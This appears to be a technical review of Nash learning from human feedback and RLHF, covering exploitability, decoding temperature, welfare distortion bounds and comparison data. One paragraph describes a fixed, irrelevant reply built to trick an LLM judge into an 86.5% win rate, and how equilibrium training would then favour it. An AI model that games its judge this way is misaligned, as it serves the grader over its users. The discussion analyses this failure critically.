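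The same five scorers then evaluated the results. On one set of test prompts, the trained version of the image generator SDXL beat the original 77.7% of the time on average, compared with 74.2% for online DPO. On another set, the averages were 77.0% and 72.0%. However, on that second set the original won slightly more often on the scorer that checks whether an image matches its prompt. Hu and colleagues also found that an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, did best on most measures when training kept it equally close to the reference policy and the previous policy. This supports keeping a model close to both policies, as several of the language-model algorithms do.

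A judge that compares responses in pairs could in principle produce cyclic preferences, but it is still a single rater, and its errors differ from the disagreements of a population. If PaLM 2 picks one model's summaries 60% of the time, that is one judge's rate across many posts, and we can't infer from it whether 40% of people would have been unhappy with the result. Munos and colleagues trained their preference model on human choices, but no people judged the finished models.

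A flawed judge is a particular problem for a method that looks for unbeatable responses. In one study cited by *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, a fixed reply that was unrelated to the question and designed to trick the judge had a win rate of 86.5% on the same benchmark. If the judge preferred such a reply to every ordinary answer, the reply would be the Condorcet winner, and the exact equilibrium policy would always produce it. Training that came closer to the equilibrium would then make the model worse for its users.

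### How decoding changes the lottery

A trained policy's output reaches users through decoding, which picks each token using the model's probabilities. Its main setting is the temperature, T. Decoding raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the policy unchanged, and a temperature near zero makes decoding almost always pick the most probable token.

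Lowering the sampling temperature can make a model exploitable without changing its parameters. Suppose a model has learned the equilibrium of the earlier cycle, playing a 30% of the time, b 50% and c 20%, and each response is a single token. At a temperature of 0.7, it plays them about 28%, 57% and 15% of the time, and a rival that always plays a wins 51.9% of comparisons against it. At a temperature near zero, the model always plays b, and its exploitability rises from 0 to 0.2. The effect is harder to predict with longer responses, because the most probable first token may lead to a response that is not the most probable overall.

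*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* tested its models at a temperature of 0.001, so the answers the judge saw reflected almost none of any mixture the models had learned. It also tested only policies from individual rounds, while the convergence theorem covers the average of the policies from all rounds. Munos and colleagues drew random samples from their models, so their win rates reflect the randomness in the policies.

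Low temperatures do no harm if the model already gives most of the probability to a Condorcet winner. They may help, by removing the randomness left by the KL penalty. But if the reference policy favours a less popular response, a low temperature can make the trained model produce that response almost every time, even if the model only slightly favours it. In the earlier example, 51% of users prefer x to y, but the reference policy produces x only 10% of the time and the trained policy 28% of the time. Near zero temperature, the trained policy would almost always produce y, which most users like less.

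Another option is to compute the lottery when the user asks the question. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) draw N responses from an existing model, use a preference model to compare every pair, solve for the equilibrium lottery over those N, and pick a response from it. This requires no training, and the temperature setting cannot distort the final draw, but with 16 responses each prompt takes 120 comparisons. On three datasets the method clearly improved on the starting model, and on summaries it matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model.

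Hosseini and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, exploitability is at most three times the preference model's typical error divided by the probability of the rarest possible response. If that probability is one in a million, the bound is informative only if the typical error is below about 0.00003 percentage points. They also show that no method can do much better in the worst case. The guarantee is therefore of little use for open-ended text, where most possible responses are far rarer than one in a million.

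### Missing measurements and use in practice

None of these experiments trained a new rival against a finished language model to see how badly the model could lose. Such a test would take a lot of compute but would be informative, because any rival that wins sets a minimum for the model's exploitability. The artificial game of Tiapkin and colleagues and the colour task come closest to this test, because both have a short list of responses and known win rates.

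Response diversity has received little attention too. The colour task's results include the probability of each answer, but *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* acknowledges that it did not measure how varied its models' responses were. None of the experiments measure average utility, which would require knowing how well each response serves each user. A judge's choice between two responses shows only which one the judge prefers, not by how much.

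These papers also don't report any large laboratory using NLHF to train a model that it has released. Several of the researchers, including some of Maura-Rivero and colleagues, work at Google DeepMind, which is evidence of research interest but not of deployment. Laboratories often keep their training methods secret, so some may use NLHF without saying so.

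## Average utility, distortion and the guarantee for the equilibrium

Win rates alone determine the equilibrium policy, so a policy could be unbeaten and still do little for its users if most of them barely care which response they get. Gölz and colleagues measured how much average utility can be lost this way and proved a limit on the loss.

### What comparisons leave out

The average utility of a response x, written AvgUtil(x), is the mean of u(x) over all users. The average utility of a policy π is the mean over its responses as well:

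AvgUtil(π) = the sum, over all x, of π(x) · AvgUtil(x).

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B. For 60% of users, A has utility 0.2 and B has utility 0. For the other 40%, A has utility 0 and B has utility 1. The average utility of A is 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.12 and that of B is 0.4 · 1 = 0.40, so always producing B is more than three times as good. But if users always choose the response with higher utility for them, A wins 60% of comparisons and the equilibrium policy always produces A. The comparisons would be the same if the 60% valued A at 1, or at 0.001.

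Errors provide some of the missing information, because users make more of them when less is at stake. At β = 4, a user in the larger group chooses A with probability σ(0.8), or 69%, while a user in the smaller group chooses B with probability σ(4), or 98%. A then wins about 42% of comparisons (0.6 · 0.69 + 0.4 · 0.02), and B wins 58%. At β = 20, users in the larger group choose A 98% of the time. They are almost as reliable as the users with five times as much at stake, and A wins 59% of comparisons.

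| β | Users who gain 0.2 choose their favourite | Users who gain 1 choose their favourite | Win rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 73% | 56% |
| 4 | 69% | 98% | 58% |
| 20 | 98% | over 99.9% | 41% |
| no errors | 100% | 100% | 40% |

The win rate depends on how far each group's choices are from 50%. At β = 1, the smaller group's choices are 4.6 times as far from 50% as the larger group's, close to the true five-to-one ratio of their potential gains. The ratio of distances drops to 2.5 at β = 4 and to 1.04 at β = 20. The majority of choices switches from B to A at a β of about 8.

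Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, describe the same behaviour in terms of perception. Each user perceives the utility of each response with random noise and chooses the response that seems better. The standard deviation of the noise is proportional to 1/β and is about 0.32 at β = 4 and 0.06 at β = 20. At β = 4, the noise often reverses a utility gap of 0.2 but rarely a gap of 1.

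If one user judged the same pair many times, with independent errors, we could calculate the utility gap as log(p/(1 − p))/β, where p is the share of times the user chose the better response. But developers usually have only a few comparisons from each of many users, and the win rate pools them. Pooling would do no harm if the probability of choosing x rose linearly with u(x) − u(y). The win rate would then be 1/2 plus a constant times AvgUtil(x) − AvgUtil(y), and the response with the higher average utility would always win. Gölz and colleagues mention a 2011 model with this property, in which each user votes for a response with a probability equal to its utility, so that the vote totals estimate total utility. The logistic curve is not linear, however, and Halpern and colleagues point out that under any curved choice rule, even with only two responses, different populations can have the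 same win rates but different gaps in average utility.

### Distortion

For a given population, consider the ratio of the best permitted policy's average utility to that of the policy a method produces. The method's distortion is the worst case of this ratio over all populations, assuming unlimited comparisons. A method with a distortion of 2 always gives users at least half the average utility that the best permitted policy would.

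In the example without errors, the ratio is 0.40/0.12, or about 3.3. "Best policy" here means the best among policies that give all users the same lottery. Giving each user their own favourite would raise the average utility to 0.52, but a shared lottery cannot do that.

Voting theorists introduced distortion in 2006, and most of their results assume that voters make no errors. Under that assumption, the equilibrium's distortion is unbounded. If the larger group in the example valued A at 0.001 instead of 0.2, the equilibrium policy would still always produce A, but the ratio would be 667, and it would grow without limit as the value approached zero. Researchers often rule out such cases by requiring each voter's utilities to add up to one. Even then, according to *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026), the lowest possible distortion with m options grows as m² for deterministic rules and as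 √m for randomised ones. Both are too large to be useful for a language model, because it can write so many different responses.

### The model

Gölz and colleagues avoid this growth by assuming that users make errors of a particular kind. They consider one prompt with a finite list of responses. Each user follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities. Any mixture of users is possible, but β is the same for everyone, so the win rate is

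p(x ≻ y) = the average over users of σ(β(u(x) − u(y))).

The users who provide comparisons are a random sample of the population that the policy will serve. Each may compare one pair or several, and a user's answers may be related in any way, such as all coming from a single consistent ranking. Utilities do not have to add up to one, but the results also cover the case where they do, which is the one voting theorists usually study.

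The model treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out how well a preference model generalises from one prompt to another. It also assumes that the trained policy can take any permitted form for each prompt. These are strong simplifications, as is the common β.

### Replacing the curve with straight lines

A straight choice curve would cause no distortion, so the proof bounds the logistic curve from above by two straight lines. Let g = u(x) − u(y) be a user's gain from x over y, which lies between −1 and 1.

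For g ≥ 0, the curve gets flatter as g increases, so it lies below its tangent at g = 0. The slope of σ at zero is 1/4, which we call L. This gives

σ(βg) − 1/2 ≤ β · L · g.

For g < 0, the curve gets steeper as g increases towards zero. It therefore lies below the chord, the straight line that joins its points at g = −1 and g = 0. The chord rises from σ(−β), which equals 1 − σ(β), to 1/2. This gives

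σ(βg) − 1/2 ≤ β · ℓ · g, where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

The chord is flatter than the tangent, so ℓ is smaller than L. At β = 4, for example, ℓ is about 0.12 and L is 0.25.

The next step combines the two bounds into one that holds for every user:

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) − 1/2 ≤ β(L · u(x) − ℓ · u(y)).

If the user likes x at least as much as y, the tangent gives β(L · u(x) − L · u(y)). Replacing the second L with the smaller ℓ cannot decrease this expression, because u(y) is never negative. If the user prefers y, the chord gives β(ℓ · u(x) − ℓ · u(y)). Replacing the first ℓ with the larger L cannot decrease it, because u(x) is never negative.

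The right-hand side now contains each utility only in a multiplication by a constant. Averaging over users therefore turns each utility into an average utility:

p(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ β(L · AvgUtil(x) − ℓ · AvgUtil(y)).

Gölz and colleagues call this result the linearisation lemma. In the example at β = 4, with A as x and B as y, the right-hand side is 4 · (0.25 · 0.12 − 0.1205 · 0.40), which is about −0.073. A's true win rate is 0.079 below one half, so the bound holds and is fairly close.

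Swapping x and y gives a lower bound on the same win rate:

p(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≥ β(ℓ · AvgUtil(x) − L · AvgUtil(y)).

So if two responses tie, the average utility of one is at most L/ℓ times that of the other, where L/ℓ is about 2.07 at β = 4. The guarantee for the equilibrium has the same factor.

### From win rates to average utility

Let π be the equilibrium policy and q the permitted policy with the highest average utility. The rest of the proof takes four steps:

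1. No permitted rival beats the equilibrium policy on average, and q is a permitted rival, so p(π ≻ q) ≥ 1/2.
2. Averaging the lemma over responses x from π and y from q gives p(π ≻ q) − 1/2 ≤ β(L · AvgUtil(π) − ℓ · AvgUtil(q)).
3. The left-hand side of this inequality is at least zero by step 1, so L · AvgUtil(π) ≥ ℓ · AvgUtil(q).
4. Dividing gives AvgUtil(q)/AvgUtil(π) ≤ L/ℓ.

The developer does not need to know q, β or anyone's utilities, because the equilibrium policy is preferred with probability at least 1/2 against every permitted policy, including q.

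To write the factor out, note that σ(β) − 1/2 equals (1/2)(1 − e^−β)/(1 + e^−β). Therefore

L/ℓ = β/(4(σ(β) − 1/2)) = (β/2) · (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

The factor does not depend on the number of responses. The table shows the factor for several values of β, along with the share of the best achievable average utility that it guarantees. The second column shows how often a user would choose a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1.

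| β | Worst possible error rate | Distortion at most | Share guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 2.07 | 48% |
| 4.6 | 1.0% | 2.34 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 20% |
| 20 | about 2 in a billion | 10.00 | 10% |

For large β the factor is close to β/2. It approaches 1 as β falls to zero, because the part of the logistic curve that users' choices depend on becomes almost straight. Gölz and colleagues also prove that no method that learns from one comparison per user and serves a shared lottery can guarantee a better factor. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues prove that RLHF with a limit on the size of rewards can come within a constant multiple of this factor when the comparison data and the reference policy have the same distribution of responses.

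In the example with A and B, the majority switches from B to A at a β of about 8. Just above that value, the equilibrium policy always produces A and comes close to the limit, with a ratio of 3.3 and a factor of 4.0. At β = 20 the ratio is still 3.3, but the factor is 10. At β = 4 the policy always produces B and loses nothing, although the factor allows it to lose about half.

### How large is β?

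The guarantee is informative only if we have some idea of β. Gölz and colleagues suggest imagining a user who compares the worst possible response, with utility 0, to the best, with utility 1. If the user would choose the worst response 1% of the time, β is log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, and the factor is 2.34, which they call quite reasonable for a worst case.

The result is not very sensitive to the error rate, which was assumed to be 1% for illustration. A rate of 5% gives a β of 2.9 and a factor of 1.64, and a rate of 0.1% gives a β of 6.9 and a factor of 3.46. A guarantee of 43% of the achievable average utility would be poor if the developer could ask users how much they valued each response, but it is the best possible guarantee for a shared lottery based on single comparisons.

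### Limits on the policy

The proof requires only that the set of permitted policies has an equilibrium and contains q. Gölz and colleagues note that any closed convex set will do. A set is convex if every mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted, and closed if it includes its boundary. The policies within a KL budget τ form such a set, because the KL divergence of a mixture is never more than the weighted average of the divergences of its parts. So do the policies within a limit on the χ² divergence, another measure of how far a policy is from the reference policy. Convexity matters because a majority cycle would leave no unbeaten policy if only single responses were permitted.

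The guarantee also covers the earlier example with a weak, a middling and a strong response, where a restriction on the policy led RLHF and NLHF to different policies. Dividing the scores by log 9 turns them into utilities between 0 and 1, with a β of log 9, or about 2.2. The equilibrium policy has an average utility of 0.32, and the best permitted policy has 0.33. The ratio is 1.06, within the limit of 1.37.

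The guarantee compares the equilibrium policy only with the best permitted policy, so it doesn't count the utility lost to the restriction. In the earlier example with A and B at β = 4, if the reference policy produces B only 10% of the time, a KL budget of 0.1 lets a policy produce B at most about 26% of the time. The equilibrium policy reaches that limit, so it matches the best permitted policy. But its average utility is only 0.19, less than half of the 0.40 that users would get without the budget.

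### The guarantee with a KL penalty

With a KL penalty instead of a budget, it is still true that no policy at least as close to the reference policy beats the equilibrium policy. The four steps therefore apply with q as the policy with the highest average utility among those at least as close, and the equilibrium policy gets at least the share ℓ/L of q's average utility. Conversely, Gölz and colleagues prove that every equilibrium policy under a KL budget is also an equilibrium policy for some penalty weight λ.

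This guarantee is weaker than it may first appear, because the penalty limits both the trained policy and the policies it is compared with. When the penalty is very heavy, all of these policies barely differ from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues therefore do not define distortion this way for methods in general, since a method that always returned the reference policy would have a perfect distortion of 1 under that definition.

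Suppose β is 4 and the reference policy produces A and B equally often. At λ = 0.1, the trained policy produces B 69% of the time and has an average utility of 0.31. No policy with the same KL divergence does better, so it easily meets the guarantee, but a policy that always produced B would have an average utility of 0.40. At λ = 0.008, the value that Munos and colleagues used, the trained policy produces B more than 99.9% of the time, so its average utility is almost 0.40.

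The penalised game also limits the loss relative to policies further from the reference policy. Write K(π) for the KL divergence of π from the reference policy. Rearranging the payoff shows that the equilibrium policy π has a win rate of at least 1/2 − λ(K(q) − K(π)) against any policy q. If q is further away than π, the same steps as before give

AvgUtil(π) ≥ (ℓ/L) · AvgUtil(q) − 4λ(K(q) − K(π))/β.

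A rival that always produces a response which the reference policy writes 1% of the time has a KL divergence of 4.6, so at λ = 0.008 and β = 4 the extra loss is at most 0.037. If the reference policy writes the response only once in 10²⁰ attempts, the extra loss could be as much as 0.37. A single long response is often that improbable, but a rival that spreads its probability over many similar answers would have a much smaller KL divergence.

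### Stopping short of the equilibrium

Training does not reach the equilibrium exactly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a simple rule for what this costs. If a policy π has exploitability ε, no permitted rival has an average margin of more than ε over it. Its win rate against q is then at least 1/2 − ε/2. Using this in place of 1/2 in step 1 gives

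AvgUtil(π) ≥ (ℓ/L) · AvgUtil(q) − ε/(2βL).

Because L is 1/4, the last term is 2ε/β. If the best rival wins 51% of comparisons against a trained policy, ε is 0.02. At β = 4, this lowers average utility by at most 0.01.

A loss of 0.01 in average utility matters more when the best permitted policy's own average utility is low. An exploitability of 0.02 raises the limit on the ratio from 2.07 to 2.19 if that policy has an average utility of 0.40, and to 3.55 if it has 0.05. If it has less than about 0.02, there is no guarantee.

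The term also grows as β falls. The same exploitability can lower average utility by up to 0.04 at β = 1 and by up to 0.4 at β = 0.1. The distortion factor is smaller when users are unreliable, but all win rates are then close to 50%, so a small gap in win rates can correspond to a large gap in average utility. The factor of nearly 1 at low β is therefore useful only if the developer can find the equilibrium very precisely.

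Exploitability is worth measuring because this rule lets us draw conclusions about users from it, even though it is a property of the game. None of the experiments with language models measured it against a newly trained rival, so we have no value to put into the formula for a real model.

### How many comparisons it takes

Developers estimate win rates from a limited number of comparisons, so even an exact equilibrium of the estimated game may not be an equilibrium of the real one. If every estimated win rate is within ε of the true one, the loss in average utility is at most 4ε/β. Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of users who provide comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as many users.

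Suppose there are ten responses, and for each comparison the developer draws two uniformly at random, with replacement. A tenth of the draws pick the same response twice and are uninformative, so if 100,000 users compare one pair each, every pair of different responses gets about 2,000 comparisons. The standard error of each estimated win rate is then about 1.1 percentage points, and all 45 estimates are very likely to be within four points of the true win rates. At β = 4, errors of that size reduce average utility by at most 0.04.

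Collecting more comparisons from each user improves the bound only until each has given about 1/μ² comparisons, where μ is the probability of drawing the rarest response. In the example, that limit is 100 comparisons per user. Extra answers cannot fully replace extra users because one user may always give the same answer for the same pair.

The choice of pairs affects how fast the estimates improve but not the distortion factor, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. The factor is therefore the same whether the developer draws the two responses independently or together. It also applies to data in which users rank several responses at once, like the rankings used to train InstructGPT.

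Choosing pairs during training can save many comparisons. Brodkey and colleagues analyse an algorithm that draws one response from its current policy and the other at random from the rest. The number of comparisons needed for a given exploitability is proportional to m − 1, where m is the number of responses, rather than to m(m − 1)/2, as it is when all pairs are equally likely to be chosen. This is a fivefold saving with ten responses and a fiftyfold saving with 100.

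For a single population with ten responses, a KL budget of 0.5 and a million comparisons, their theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that exploitability is below about 0.06 when pairs are chosen adaptively and below about 0.14 when they are chosen at random. At β = 4, exploitability at these levels lowers average utility by at most 0.03 and 0.07 respectively. The true losses are probably much smaller, since the theorem covers the worst case. But all these results treat each response as a separate item on a short list. A language model can write so many responses that most pairs will never appear in the data, and the precision of the win rates then depends on how well the preference model generalises.

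### Populations that agree

The distortion factor allows for any disagreement among users, however extreme. Brodkey and colleagues prove a second bound that is better when users largely agree. They apply the linearisation lemma to each user's shortfall, which is the utility of the user's favourite response minus the utility of the response served. Shortfalls also lie between 0 and 1, so the same argument shows that, at equilibrium,

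average shortfall of π ≤ (L/ℓ) · average shortfall of q.

If all users share a favourite response and the policy is allowed to produce it every time, then q has no shortfall. The equilibrium policy has no shortfall either, so its distortion is 1 for any β above zero.

In the example with A and B, always producing B gives 60% of users 0.2 less utility than their favourite would, so the average shortfall is 0.12. At β = 4, the new bound therefore limits the equilibrium policy's average shortfall to at most 0.25. Giving everyone their favourite would yield an average utility of 0.52, so the policy's average utility is at least 0.27, while the distortion factor alone guarantees only 0.19. At β = 20, the new bound allows a shortfall of 1.2, which is more than the maximum possible, so only the distortion factor is informative.

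Brodkey and colleagues also measured distortion directly, using ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities and used them to simulate one comparison per person for training. Using ratings held back from training, they computed the distortion of the NLHF lottery for the whole population and for five overlapping groups. The highest of these six distortions averaged 1.27 at β = 4 and 1.28 when choices contained no errors, although the theory gives no finite limit in the second case. The average distortion for the whole population cannot be higher than these values.

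This test is rather easy, however. An untrained lottery that served the four coffees equally often had a highest distortion of only 1.12. When no coffee is much worse than the others for any group, even a poor choice loses little. A stronger test would include responses that a minority values highly and a majority values slightly less than another response, since the equilibrium policy can lose the most for such populations.

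## Why no other shared lottery can guarantee more

If each user compares one pair and the list of responses is long, no method can give a better welfare guarantee than the equilibrium policy from the same comparisons. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct populations that want different responses but give the same comparisons.

### A population in which everything ties

Call one of the responses a. A minority of users gets utility 1 from a and 0 from every other response. The majority gets 0 from a and a small utility ε from each of the others. Let the minority's share of the population be

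(σ(βε) − 1/2)/(σ(β) + σ(βε) − 1).

Every win rate is then exactly 1/2. Each user values all responses other than *a* equally, so any two of them tie. When *a* is compared with another response *b*, the minority strongly favours *a* and the majority weakly favours *b*, and this split between the groups makes their preferences cancel out.

Suppose β is 4.6 and ε is 0.05. A minority user chooses a 99.0% of the time, 49.0 percentage points more often than a coin flip. A majority user chooses b 55.7% of the time, 5.7 points more often than a coin flip. It takes about 8.56 majority users to cancel one minority user, so the two groups cancel out when the minority is 10.5% of the population. But a minority user has 20 times as much at stake as a majority user. The average utility of a is therefore 0.105, which is 2.34 times (20/8.56) the average utility of every other response, 0.045.

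As ε shrinks, this ratio approaches L/ℓ, the factor in the equilibrium's guarantee. The factor is 2.35 when β = 4.6 (the earlier figure of 2.34 used β = log 99, which is slightly smaller). The proof of the guarantee replaced the choice curve with two straight lines, and the users in this population are almost exactly at the points where those lines touch the curve.

### Relabelling the responses

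A developer who knew about response a would always produce it, but the comparisons contain no information about it, because whichever two responses a new user sees, the user is equally likely to prefer either one.

With 100 responses, there are 100 versions of this population, one for each choice of a. All of them generate the same data, so a method produces the same lottery, on average, in every version. The probabilities in that lottery sum to one, so at least one response has a probability of 1% or less. In the version where that response is a, the method's average utility is at most 0.01 · 0.105 + 0.99 · 0.045, or about 0.045. The best policy achieves 0.105, which is 2.31 times as much. The same calculation gives a ratio of 1.40 with two responses, 2.06 with ten and 2.33 with 1,000.

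More data doesn't help, because more users only add more coin tosses. Brodkey and colleagues prove that the limit holds at every sample size, even if the developer picks each pair based on earlier answers. It also holds for policies that are given information about the user, if that information is unrelated to what the user wants.

Gölz and colleagues point out that the best policy here is still undetermined even if the developer knows the choice model and β exactly, because users differ. Wang and colleagues had already shown that comparisons may not determine the best policy if the developer doesn't know the choice model.

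### What "optimal" means

The equilibrium policy is minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a better worst-case ratio, but it isn't the best choice for every population. In the population above, all responses tie, so every lottery is an equilibrium policy, including one that never produces response a. In the earlier example with A and B at β = 20, the equilibrium policy always produces A, although B has 3.3 times the average utility. A method that produced B given those win rates would do worse in any population that has the same win rates but a higher average utility for A.

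The result also requires a large number of possible responses. A uniform lottery, which ignores the comparisons and produces each of m responses equally often, always gets at least 1/m of the best average utility. With five responses it guarantees 1/5, which is better than the equilibrium's guarantee of 1/10 at β = 20.

With only two responses, a policy that mixes them can have a better worst-case ratio than the equilibrium policy, even at β = 4.6. Suppose a policy produces the majority's choice 64% of the time and the other response 36% of the time. If the majority's choice is the better response, the policy gets at least 64% of the best average utility. If the majority's choice is the worse response, its average utility is at least 43% of the other's, so the policy gets at least 0.36 + 0.64 · 0.43, or about 64%, of the best. The worst ratio is therefore about 1.57, compared with 2.35 for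 the equilibrium policy. This difference matters little for open-ended text but could matter for a choice among a few options, such as the four coffees.

A tight KL budget can also reduce the unavoidable loss. The lower bound assumes a budget large enough to permit every lottery. If there are 100 responses, the reference policy produces them equally often, and the budget is 0.1, then no permitted policy can produce response a more than about 8% of the time. The unavoidable ratio in this family of populations then falls from 2.31 to 1.09.

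### Ratios and absolute losses

One could object that the ratio is worst when very little is at stake. The table shows the same construction at β = 4.6 with different values of ε.

| ε | Minority share | Average utility of a | Average utility of the others | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45.5% | 0.455 | 0.273 | 1.67 | 0.182 |
| 0.2 | 30.5% | 0.305 | 0.139 | 2.19 | 0.166 |
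| 0.05 | 10.5% | 0.105 | 0.045 | 2.34 | 0.060 |
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 0.023 | 0.010 | 2.35 | 0.013 |

At ε = 0.01, users lose 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1 from missing a, which seems too small to matter much. At ε = 0.5, the ratio is much lower, but the loss is 14 times as large.

The ratio also depends on where zero sits on the utility scale. Adding 1 to every utility changes nobody's choices, but it turns 0.105/0.045 into 1.105/1.045, or about 1.06. If zero stands for a dangerous answer instead of a useless one, ordinary answers all lie well above zero, so the ratios between them shrink.

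Both points are fair, but the case for the equilibrium policy doesn't rest on the ratio. The difference between a and the other responses is largest at an ε of about 0.37, where it is 0.197. By the relabelling argument, no method can guarantee a smaller loss than this when there are many responses. The equilibrium policy never loses more. To see why, let g be the utility that a user would gain if a response from the best permitted policy q replaced one from the equilibrium policy π. For every g between −1 and 1,

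g ≤ 0.2 + 1.64 · (σ(βg) − 1/2).

Averaging over users and responses gives

AvgUtil(q) − AvgUtil(π) ≤ 0.2 + 1.64 · (p(q ≻ π) − 1/2).

The last term is at most zero because q does not beat π, so the loss is at most 0.2, or 0.197 with unrounded constants. The same argument holds for any β, so the equilibrium policy is minimax optimal for absolute losses as well as for ratios. The bound on the absolute loss is about 0.40 at β = 20 and approaches 0.5 as errors disappear, while the bound on the ratio grows indefinitely. The bound on the absolute loss does not depend on where the scale starts.

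Ratios avoid the problem of the zero point if we measure down from each user's favourite, as Brodkey and colleagues do with their shortfalls. In the population with ε = 0.05, always producing response a gives each majority user a shortfall of 0.05, which averages to 0.045 over all users. Always producing another response gives each minority user a shortfall of 1, which averages to 0.105. The ratio of these averages is again 2.34, so no method can improve on the factor L/ℓ for shortfalls either.

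### Several comparisons from each user

If each user compares several pairs, one user's answers may be correlated, and a developer who tracks which answers came from the same user can use this to identify response *a*. Suppose every user compares *a* with two other responses, making independent errors. Minority users nearly always choose *a* both times, so across the population *a* wins both comparisons or loses both 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% for any other response.

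But identifying response a doesn't show whether it is good. Consider a mirror-image population in which the minority gets 0 from a and 1 from every other response, while the majority gets 0.05 from a and 0 from the others. All win rates are still 1/2, and a still wins or loses both comparisons 55.6% of the time, but a is now the worst response. Two independent comparisons per user cannot distinguish this population from the original. The safest policy across the two populations chooses response a with probability 1/2 and has a ratio of 1.40 in each, so no method limited to two comparisons per user can guarantee a better ratio. A third comparison per user separates the populations, because a wins all three 17.9% of the time in the original and 15.5% in the mirror image.

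Most voting rules don't use such patterns. Gölz and colleagues show that the original limit still applies to any rule that gives a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m, where m is the number of responses. A Condorcet loser is a response that loses to every other response head to head. The equilibrium policy and the Borda rule, which picks the response with the highest average win rate, both meet this condition.

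In the proof, a loses slightly more than half of its comparisons with each other response. For example, if the majority's utility for the other responses rises from 0.05 to 0.051, a wins only 49.9% of comparisons against each of them. Enough data will reveal that a is a Condorcet loser, so the rule almost never produces it, although its average utility is still 2.29 times that of the others. With a smaller increase in utility, a smaller ε and a longer list, the ratio gets as close to L/ℓ as we like, however many comparisons each user makes. The limit also applies to rules that give nearly all the probability to a Condorcet winner, but there the proof raises the majority's utility for just one of the other responses.

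Alipour and Goyal note that serving a randomly chosen user's favourite response does not meet the condition. Suppose there are 100 responses and each user names a response as their favourite with probability proportional to e^(βu). In the population with ε = 0.05, this rule produces response a about 6% of the time, which lowers the ratio from 2.31 to 2.16. It does much worse in other populations, so a rule that violates the condition does not necessarily have a better guarantee.

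Here the response with the highest average utility is a Condorcet loser, meaning it loses every head-to-head vote. Refusing to serve Condorcet losers excludes it, even though that sounds like a minimum standard for a voting rule. A developer who wants to do better must sometimes serve such a response, and most users may find that hard to accept.

### Asking users for more

Gölz and colleagues left open whether a little extra information could overcome the limit. Enough independent repeats of each comparison by the same user would reveal the utility gaps and so allow a ratio of 1. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) works out how many repeats this takes when people compare AI models on a set of tasks. The number per user grows with the logarithm of the precision required, so each tenfold gain in precision adds the same number of repeats.

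The paper also proves that no method can work with substantially fewer repeats, using a more general version of the mirror-image argument. Each user has some probability of preferring model A to model B. For any number of repeats d, the proof constructs two populations in which these probabilities have the same average, the same average square and so on up to the d-th power. The results of d repeats depend only on those averages, so they look the same in both populations. However, A has the higher average utility in one population and B in the other.

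Other approaches rely on structure in people's preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe two studies in which a user's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response. Under mild conditions on that structure, two comparisons per user are enough to recover the whole distribution of user types. The mirror-image populations show that two comparisons are not enough without some such condition. In another study, asking users to pick the best of three responses gives nearly complete information, again under structural conditions. Developers could also record how long users take to choose, which gives information about how strongly they prefer one response.

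Research on elections has lowered distortion by asking voters for some of their utilities, or which candidates exceed a threshold, as Alipour and Goyal mention. Ratings of responses would provide similar information. If everyone used the same scale, a would clearly have the higher average, at 0.105 against 0.045.

However, people use rating scales differently. If majority users gave full marks to whatever they liked best, the other responses would average 0.895, and response a would look far worse than the others. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) studies users whose rating thresholds are unknown, and proves that recovering a ranking takes many more questions with ratings than with comparisons. It recommends comparisons when a fine-grained ranking is needed. The paper is about ranking, not average utility, so it doesn't rule out using ratings to learn how much users care. But a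 developer would first have to find out what each user's ratings mean.

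## How reward-based training and deterministic voting rules compare

Standard RLHF can learn from the same comparisons as NLHF, but its welfare guarantee is weaker. Its worst case is at most twice as bad as NLHF's if developers draw the compared responses independently and the policy doesn't have to stay close to a reference policy. When the policy does have to stay close, RLHF can in theory do far worse than NLHF.

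### What a fitted reward measures

Suppose developers have unlimited comparisons on one prompt and drew the two responses in each pair independently from the same source. Let s(y) be the share of these draws that are y. The Borda score of x is its average win rate against a draw:

Borda(x) = the sum, over all y, of s(y) · p(x ≻ y).

A draw of x against itself counts as half a win. Now fit a single Bradley-Terry reward r to the comparisons. At the best fit, no small change in r(x) can make the data more probable. Comparisons of x with y pull r(x) up or down in proportion to p(x ≻ y) − σ(r(x) − r(y)), the gap between the true win rate and the fitted one. Weighted by s(y), these pulls have to cancel, so

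the sum, over all y, of s(y) · σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Borda(x).

If we replace r(x) on the left with a number t, we get a function of t that is the same for every response. It increases with t because each of its terms does. So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The proof doesn't require the win rates to come from a Bradley-Terry model, so the result holds for any mixture of users.

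Halpern and colleagues give this proof and trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) stated the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*, which treats the raters' identities as one example of context missing from the reward model's input.

The shares s(y) can therefore determine which response RLHF favours. In the colour task of Maura-Rivero and colleagues, 60% of voters ranked blue > red > green and 40% ranked red > green > blue. Red has a higher Borda score than blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the draws.

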